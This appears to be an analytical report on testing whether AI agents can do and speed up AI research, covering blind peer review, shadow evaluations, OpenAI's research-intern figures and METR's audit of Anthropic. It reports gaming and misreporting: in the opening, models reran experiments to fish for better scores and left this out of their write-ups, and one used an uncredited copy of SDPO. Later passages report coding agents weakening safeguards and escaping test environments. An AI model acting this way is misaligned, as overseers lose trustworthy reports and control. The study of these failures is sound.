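Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which gave them more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye found this by reading the models' working notes, so even with a numerical test, people had to investigate how the models got their scores.

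The test also went out of date within months, because newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training by the time Epoch AI was ready to publish. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it based its method on a partial copy of SDPO without saying so, and still fell short of the original. This result is useful evidence about whether AI can carry out a known idea, but it can't show whether Astra would have come up with such an idea itself.

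### Sending AI papers to blind reviewers

A simple way to judge open-ended research by an AI is to send its paper to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In 2025, three papers by Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, went through blind review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, the startup Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted for the main program of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and respond to reviewers.

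These were real achievements, and the reviewers had no reason to favor either company. But a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the acceptances. If a mediocre paper has, say, a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. It could then truthfully say "Our AI wrote a paper that passed peer review", but you could infer very little from that about the next paper the system writes. Sakana's result is easier to interpret because we know it submitted three.

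Reviewers also often disagree with each other. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and the other rejects about half of those, they disagree on about 25.

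A single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence. Reviewers may have only a few hours for each paper and sometimes know little about its subject, and NeurIPS tells them to examine the main arguments without checking every line. A well-written paper with a subtle mistake can therefore be accepted, which is a particular worry with language models because they write fluently.

Blind review would be a much better test if a company announced in advance how many papers it would submit, disclosed what work people had done on them, and published every decision. Submitting 40 papers would also average out much of the disagreement among reviewers.

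### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave it the main question from a finished but unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade its work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the authors have spent months on the question, so they know the subject much better than an ordinary reviewer and can tell whether the agent made any progress.

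The team used two papers researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether people can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. TabPFN can become less accurate without warning when the data change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off for harmful changes but not for harmless ones.

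Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, and full internet access. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering except fixing one bug in the software that ran them. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the runs, 9 underestimated the agents, expecting them to get trapped in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

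The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. They rejected good ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

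Kirgis and colleagues list poor judgment of what makes research publishable as one of five recurring failures. The others are:

- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback and heard about many of the flaws that the authors later found. They mostly responded by adding caveats.
- **Not starting over.** Neither agent abandoned its approach and began again, although both had the tools and the time.
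- **Poor use of resources.** Both left more than half their model credits unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- **Forgetting instructions.** Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The team then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software, in case the team's setup was to blame. Sol did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. This time it spent too quickly rather than too slowly, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours with no money.

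### How far two rejections go

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would produce an acceptable paper. If that were right, and the two projects were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. Ten failures in a row would be much stronger evidence against the forecast, because a system with a 30% success rate would fail all ten less than 3% of the time. The reviews are more informative than the count, because neither paper came close to being acceptable and both failed in similar ways.

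The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already worked out their own answers to the questions. Some members of the core team also disclosed that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team tried to compensate by giving the agents generous budgets and an extra day, and by publishing the reviews and logs. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain why both agents ignored a page limit. But it might explain why the team describes the deeper problem as a lack of creativity, while some of their coauthors call it faulty reasoning or getting stuck on an early belief.

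The design may also have pushed the agents toward weak papers, because they had to submit one even if they had found nothing. The original authors had months and far more computing power, but more time or computing power might not have helped the agents, since they left so much of what they had unused.

The team saw no evidence of agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments to get a better review. In Owen and Bye's test, by contrast, both models inflated their scores. This may be because they had a number to raise, but neither study is large enough to establish that.

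These results are for models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors. They had earlier left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, which might also help explain its poor result in Epoch AI's test. Until someone repeats the shadow evaluations with the newest models, a company could reasonably say that the two rejections are out of date, though it could also settle the question by paying for ten more evaluations.

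*Into the Unknown* (2026) shows how to make such tests larger and stricter. It has 15 open problems, each proposed by a scientist as the next step from their own earlier paper. The scientist decides in advance what would count as a successful follow-up, and the agent gets the rules of conduct before it starts. One rule is that every number in its paper must match an entry in the experiment logs. A separate integrity checklist identifies papers that shouldn't be believed, however good their results look.

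### Work graded to an employer's standard

Employers routinely judge open-ended work without a theory of innovation. In October 2026, Epoch AI took this approach with six models, giving them 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff judged the results by the standards they would expect an employee to meet.

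The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model scoring 65% on a task has still failed it. For example, a research report could meet 13 of 20 requirements, with tidy charts and correct arithmetic, and still get its main conclusion wrong.

Astra came close to doing that. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blank answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would wonder why so many answers were blank.

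The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. According to Hong and colleagues, they could suggest promising research directions but, like the agents in the shadow evaluations, struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic despite being given many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

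Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a job, so people who want to know whether it can do a particular job should test it on that job.

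Averages can hide progress too. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organization now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has learned to do, a better model can get the same score as its predecessor. A company could also inflate the average by including many easy requirements.

Another approach is to count only finished projects that are good enough. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance work in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scoring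 whole projects makes a pass easier to interpret, but it gives no credit to an AI that does most of a project and leaves a person with an hour of corrections.

Neither test directly measures innovation. A system could fail Epoch AI's test because its charts are cluttered and still discover a new drug, or meet every requirement without ever having an original idea. Epoch AI's staff were also grading software that might one day do their jobs, so adding outside graders would help. But a company that claims to have any kind of AI employee should expect it to pass a test like Epoch AI's.

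### A test for "innovator"

OpenAI never published a test for level 4, so the table lists a proposed test for each meaning of innovation. Each test's organizers would publish the rules and pass marks before anyone ran the system, and all the results afterwards. People may disagree about the exact numbers, but they should debate them before seeing the scores.

| | Discovery on checkable problems | Open-ended research | Independent innovation across fields |
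|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 50 open problems that specialists consider worth a paper | 30 questions from unpublished papers in several fields | Problems the system chooses in five fields, three of which need physical experiments |
| Limits | One attempt each, with a fixed budget | One attempt each, with two weeks and a fixed budget | Two years, with the same budget as competing human teams |
| Human help | None after the instructions | Repairs to broken software or accounts | Technicians who carry out instructions |
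| Judges | A proof checker or test program, then specialists who look for earlier solutions | Three outside experts for each question, who compare the AI's paper with the original | Experts in each field, and separate laboratories that repeat the experiments |
| Pass mark | 5 new solutions | Judges prefer the AI's paper on at least 12 questions | In four fields, a confirmed result at least as valuable as the typical human team's |

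The first test requires five solutions out of 50, or 10%, while GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, or about 3%. A system with that 3% success rate would solve five or more out of 50 less than 2% of the time. The same system could do much better on an easier list, so independent specialists should choose the problems and publish them before the test.

For open-ended research, judges should compare the AI's papers with human-written ones without knowing which are which. An editor would first put both into the same style, since judges might otherwise recognize a model's writing. The AI would pass if judges preferred its paper in at least 12 of 30 comparisons. If its papers were as good as the human-written ones, judges would prefer them about half the time, and the AI would have a 90% chance of passing. If judges preferred its papers only 20% of the time, it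 would have about a 1% chance of passing.

A separate auditor would check the logs for discarded runs and invented numbers, and a false central finding would count as a loss even if the judges liked it. The system could also report that it had found no answer. This would usually count as a loss too, but the organizers should publish these cases separately, because a researcher who admits to having no answer is much more useful than one who makes something up.

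The choice of questions matters if the claim is specifically about AI research. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one. The organizers could use this list to choose questions, so that a system can't pass by being very good at a single kind of experiment.

The test for independent innovation would be expensive, and parts of it would be slow however capable the system was, because they involve physical experiments. At the start, the system and the human teams would register the problems they had chosen. The judges would rate those choices before seeing any results, so that a lucky success could not make a poor choice look good.

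The test would also need rules about what technicians can tell the system. A good technician who notices that a cell culture looks wrong will usually suggest a reason, and that suggestion might be the idea that saves the project. The organizers could let technicians report what they see but not what they think the system should do about it, and publish every message between the technicians and the system.

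## OpenAI's "automated research intern", checked against its own figures

OpenAI didn't say in advance what would count as achieving its "automated research intern", but it has published enough figures for outsiders to check the claim fairly closely. AI agents now do a lot of routine work in its research organization, and they probably complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures don't show how often the agents succeed at these longer tasks, and OpenAI never promised a success rate.

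### The goal and the definition

Altman announced the goal on a livestream in October 2025. Cawley quotes him as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to The Information, Pachocki predicted on the same livestream that AI systems would be able to do AI research at the level of a research intern.

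Both men compared AI with a person in a job. The definition OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, instead describes tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Research interns at AI companies are often doctoral students who spend a summer on one project. A good intern needs less direction as the summer goes on, and may notice that the project addresses the wrong question. The September definition doesn't require either ability. Gear Live picked out three qualifiers that make it easier to meet: the tasks are well defined, a person is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. The definition is stricter in one way, because it measures tasks by the time a skilled researcher would need. A task that takes an experienced person three days might take an intern two weeks.

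Some outsiders had expected more than OpenAI's definition requires. In March 2026, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyze data and make small scientific discoveries, but a system could meet OpenAI's definition without discovering anything. OpenAI isn't responsible for how other people described its plans, but it published the definition in the same post that announced success, so nobody could object beforehand that the target was too easy.

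Noam Brown had already made a claim closer to the original goal. In July he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That could be true even if a human intern were better at the few tasks that matter most.

### Money and activity

OpenAI published its evidence in two reports, on September 6 and November 18. The table gives the main figures. For November, it uses the figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

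| Figure | September report | November report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 | Money |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 | Money |
| Agent running time per researcher, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 | Activity |
| Success without help, 2–4 hour tasks | Not given in the text | 23% in March, 46% in October | Task success |
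| Success without help, 4–8 hour tasks | Over half of successes needed help | 13% in March, 35% in October | Task success |

The dollar figures are what outside customers would pay for the same use, which is probably more than it costs OpenAI. According to the investor Tunguz, the median researcher used $14 a day in late March, so the October figure is about 170 times higher. Over roughly the same period, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. Dividing one increase by the other wouldn't measure productivity, because researchers were also handing over far more tasks, but the comparison shows that spending is a poor measure of results.

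Spending can also rise without more work getting done. EconoTimes lists several causes that OpenAI acknowledged, including a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. If a new model writes twice as much text to fix the same bug at the same price per word, the fix costs twice as much.

The 3.1 agent-workdays measure running time, not discoveries or successful experiments, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, so they don't show a threefold speed-up. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a hopeless idea adds a full workday to the total. Tunguz suggested that the ratio might just reflect machines working 24 hours a day while people work eight. In that case, OpenAI could reach 3.1 with slightly more than one agent per person running around the clock. In practice, many researchers run several agents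 at once for part of the day, and by November more than two-thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* drew the right conclusion, that 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. It also isn't a figure for scientists alone. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

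Heavy use is still some evidence that the agents are useful, because researchers have limited time and wouldn't keep starting agents that never helped. It would be stronger evidence if they had to pay for the agents out of their own budgets.

In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI says this is correlated with the use of Codex, but also says its computing power has grown significantly. A researcher with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. The Rundown AI made the same objection in September, and noted that OpenAI had no controlled comparison with its competitors.

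A less prominent finding in the September report is more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that the questions moved to. People generally keep asking colleagues if the alternative doesn't work, so agents are probably solving many of these problems. The evidence also doesn't depend on an AI's grading. But most of these questions probably took a colleague minutes or hours to answer, not days.

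None of this directly measures research progress. In November, OpenAI listed three "outputs" of its research: lines of code changed, experiments, and its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The first two are closer to measures of activity than of progress. The index tracks how good the models are, but it would rise with more computing power as well as with better research.

OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with them, since the hardest tasks to automate will become the bottlenecks. It still concluded that the findings fit many employees' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". On the same day, Pachocki argued that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief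 scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarked that the case for a slowdown came with "the numbers against it".

### How often the agents succeed

The success rates are the most relevant evidence, because the definition is about completing tasks. OpenAI calculated them from work its researchers gave to agents, which makes them more realistic than a benchmark. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI system, judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need.

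On that basis, unassisted success doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of that improvement could come from the choice of tasks, because researchers decide what to delegate and presumably learn which jobs agents do well. OpenAI acknowledged this and cautioned that the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' capability.

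OpenAI's own figures show how large this effect could be. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users). If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, moving 43 of every 100 tasks from the second kind to the first would raise the average success rate by 23 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. That is as much as the whole reported improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks.

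A shift that large seems unlikely, though monitoring did grow notably as a share of what agents do. Delegation can also push the figures down, because researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust agents. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. So some of the improvement is almost certainly real, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

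Monitoring training runs, where agents scored 79%, seems easier than complex inference coding, where they scored 25%. A monitoring agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong, and correctly reporting no problem on a healthy run presumably counts as a success. Code that serves a model to millions of people has to be correct, fast, and compatible with a lot of existing software. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That overstates the problem, because the 75% includes any tasks that agents completed with some human help.

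The classifier is another source of error. If agents completed 30 of 100 tasks and the classifier mistook five of the 70 failures for successes, OpenAI would report 35%. A constant error of that size couldn't explain a rise from 13% to 35%, so the rise is more trustworthy than the 35% figure itself. But the rise would also be in doubt if newer models were getting better at making unfinished work look finished.

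Some evidence suggests that automatic scoring can be too generous. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are long out of date, and a classifier that reads a whole session might catch more problems than software tests do. OpenAI could check its scoring by taking a random sample of the tasks and asking the researchers who set them whether they had been able to use the results.

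In September, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, with 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 that the classifier can't judge. The chart would show a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omitted tasks may also be atypical. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis reached the right conclusion, so leaving out uncertain cases could remove much of the work that depends on judgment.

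### Whether the figures cover "a few days"

These success rates cover only tasks that would take a human up to eight hours, or one working day. The "few days" in OpenAI's definition suggests something like 16 to 32 hours, so the figures don't directly measure the most impressive part of that definition.

You can make a rough guess by extending the trend. In October, agents had about 0.85 successes for every failure on two-to-four-hour tasks (46 ÷ 54) and about 0.54 on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35 ÷ 65). Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplied these odds by about 0.63. If each further doubling did the same, which is also how METR's time-horizon curve works, the results would look like this:

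| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours (OpenAI's estimate) | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours (OpenAI's estimate) | 13% | 35% |
| 8–16 hours (extrapolation) | 7% | 25% |
| 16–32 hours (extrapolation) | 4% | 18% |

A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and researchers probably choose more carefully when delegating a task that long. The true figure could easily be half or twice as high. But even 9% would mean that agents sometimes complete such tasks alone, and OpenAI's researchers assign so much work that they would have seen this many times.

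The definition says "under human direction", though, so successes with human help also count. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%. But the share that needed help had probably fallen by October, and OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so the real rate may be much lower.

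Human interns need interventions too, and a manager who corrects an intern twice in a day wouldn't usually say the intern had failed. The size of the interventions matters, but OpenAI's figure doesn't measure it. "One or more" could mean that a researcher typed "use the other dataset", or spent an hour finding the mistake that had ruined the experiment.

The claim is probably true as OpenAI worded it. It requires only that the system can do some tasks that take a few days, with direction, so a handful of successes would be enough. A research manager who heard that OpenAI had built an intern might reasonably expect more, such as being able to assign a three-day task on Monday and usually have a sound result by Thursday. The published figures don't support that expectation, and they suggest that agents working without help would usually fail at such a task.

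Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. If an agent has an 18% chance of completing a task that would take a person 24 hours, delegating it saves an average of about 4.3 hours of work. That is worthwhile if writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour, but not if they take five hours. An agent whose failures are easy to spot can therefore be more useful than one that succeeds slightly more often but makes convincing mistakes.

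### Complaints from OpenAI's researchers

The effort of checking agents' work may explain why OpenAI's researchers rely so heavily on agents and still complain about them. In interviews for the November report, the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop", or careless machine-made work, according to The Rundown AI. Consistent with the first complaint, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' text when OpenAI classified it in September using Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

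Mistakes can also survive a first check. OpenAI released its large collection of AI-generated mathematics on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The model that wrote the papers isn't necessarily the one OpenAI's researchers use. But outsiders could read these papers, while few people will ever read most of the code and analysis that agents produce inside the company.

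OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means six people with agents get at least as much done as ten people without them, so each does at least about 1.7 times as much. The second implies a team with agents could match its output without them using 70% of the computing power.

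These answers are better evidence that researchers like the agents than that the agents make them 1.7 times faster. The trade was hypothetical, so nobody had to give up four colleagues. If a shortage of chips limits a team's research, losing people might not slow it much, and the respondents' willingness to lose them would be weaker evidence of the agents' value.

In the interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. If Codex supplied those insights, it did something that OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't require. But "helped generate" could cover a wide range of contributions, so it would be useful to see one example from the first prompt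 to the finished training run.

### Better measures

Six months before OpenAI announced its intern, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures to track how much AI research is done by AI, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still supervise it. The paper recommends using several together because each has serious weaknesses. OpenAI seems to have published two of the 14 more or less in full and parts of five others.

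| Proposed measure | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Yes, mainly in the safety reports for its models |
| Experiments comparing AI alone, people alone, and both together | Apparently none |
| Drills to see whether supervisors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Apparently none |
| Tests for misaligned behavior, such as sabotage or cheating | Yes, in its safety reports |
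| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Apparently none |
| Staff views on how they use AI and how much it helps | Partly, in the survey and interviews |
| How AI contributes to major decisions | Only a general statement that people set priorities and make these decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | Partly, by research area |
| Share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects | Apparently none |
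| Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert research | Partly, in accounts of individual incidents |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Apparently none |
| How the company divides its computing power among activities | Partly, for some training work in summer 2026 |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Partly, by comparing agent use with labor costs |
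| List of actions AI may take without approval | Apparently none |

OpenAI deserves some credit for a measure that isn't on the list, the success rate on researchers' own tasks. Chan and colleagues complain that benchmarks miss the ambiguous goals and long projects of real research, and this measure partly addresses that problem.

The experiments would test the intern claim more directly than the other missing measures. OpenAI could give the same 50 tasks to agents and to human interns, with the same amount of supervision, and have researchers grade the results without knowing whether an agent or an intern produced them. This would give "intern-level" a measurable meaning, though it would be expensive and the result would depend on which interns and tasks OpenAI chose.

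Tracking defects would be a good check on the classifier. A company would take random samples of AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs, then record whether a person had reviewed each one, what was wrong with it and when someone noticed. Defects that people find after the work is in use are especially important, because a classifier applied only to the original session would probably have counted many of those tasks as successes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tracking defects can be difficult, because people and AI often write code together and researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a paper.

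OpenAI's data on researchers' time shows which subjects they worked on. The effort OpenAI classified as safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, which the company linked to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Chan and colleagues instead want to know how much time researchers spend writing code, instructing agents and checking their output. That would show how much of the time agents save is spent reviewing their work.

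Counting attempts at subversion would be a more sensitive measure. On October 20, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their testing environments. Individual reports can't show whether such behavior is becoming more common, and a rising count might only mean that OpenAI got better at detecting it. A rate per million agent-hours, published alongside any changes in monitoring, would be more useful, particularly when agent-hours are growing this quickly.

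OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and in September it said governments should require companies to track such self-improvement. It hasn't given a date for its own next update. The most useful addition would be the success rate across all the two-to-five-day tasks that researchers delegated, along with the minutes of help each task needed.

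## What an outside audit found at Anthropic

Outsiders had to judge OpenAI's intern from figures that OpenAI chose to publish, but Anthropic allowed something closer to an audit. For eleven weeks in 2026, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic withheld most of the material behind it.

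### The threshold

A factor of two matters at Anthropic because the company's safety policy names it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
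- The cause is plausibly AI automating AI research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is stricter than it may look because a company's best earlier period is harder to double than its average. The second is looser because Anthropic wouldn't have to prove that AI was responsible.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's earlier evidence on this subject was much thinner. In its February 2026 risk report, the company concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticized that survey in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

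The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It later explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

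METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed anyone hard. But asking only the worried respondents to reconsider can move the result in only one direction. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and in the main table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

A survey about replacing researchers also misses a large part of the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing anyone. A threshold based on the pace of progress covers that case.

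METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, but for different reasons. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second reason doesn't apply to a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

### From "not yet" to "imminently"

By August, Anthropic had such a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Claude Mythos and that the company didn't plan to release. In the same risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

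The report said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic's private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

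The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, and a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.4. The difference mattered because 2 was the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

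METR saw the private version at Anthropic's invitation. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

In early November, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the filing and argues, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about possible problems, so the filing is weaker evidence than a similar statement in a product launch would be. Still, it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold almost four months earlier.

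### Eleven weeks of access

METR published its main findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

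Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts of how a future model would perform, and data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR called the access unprecedented, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR took no payment for the audit and controlled its own methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations but accepts free use of AI models from the companies it works with.

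Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could say when it had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

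### How the index works

Most of the evidence that remains public comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A single benchmark is a poor way to track progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's index gets around this by giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and choosing the numbers that best fit all the results together:

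Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 170 would score 88%, and one at 190 would score 98%. The first 20-point improvement in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 10. Measuring further progress therefore requires harder benchmarks, and the number of index points a new model gains depends partly on how much harder those benchmarks are estimated to be.

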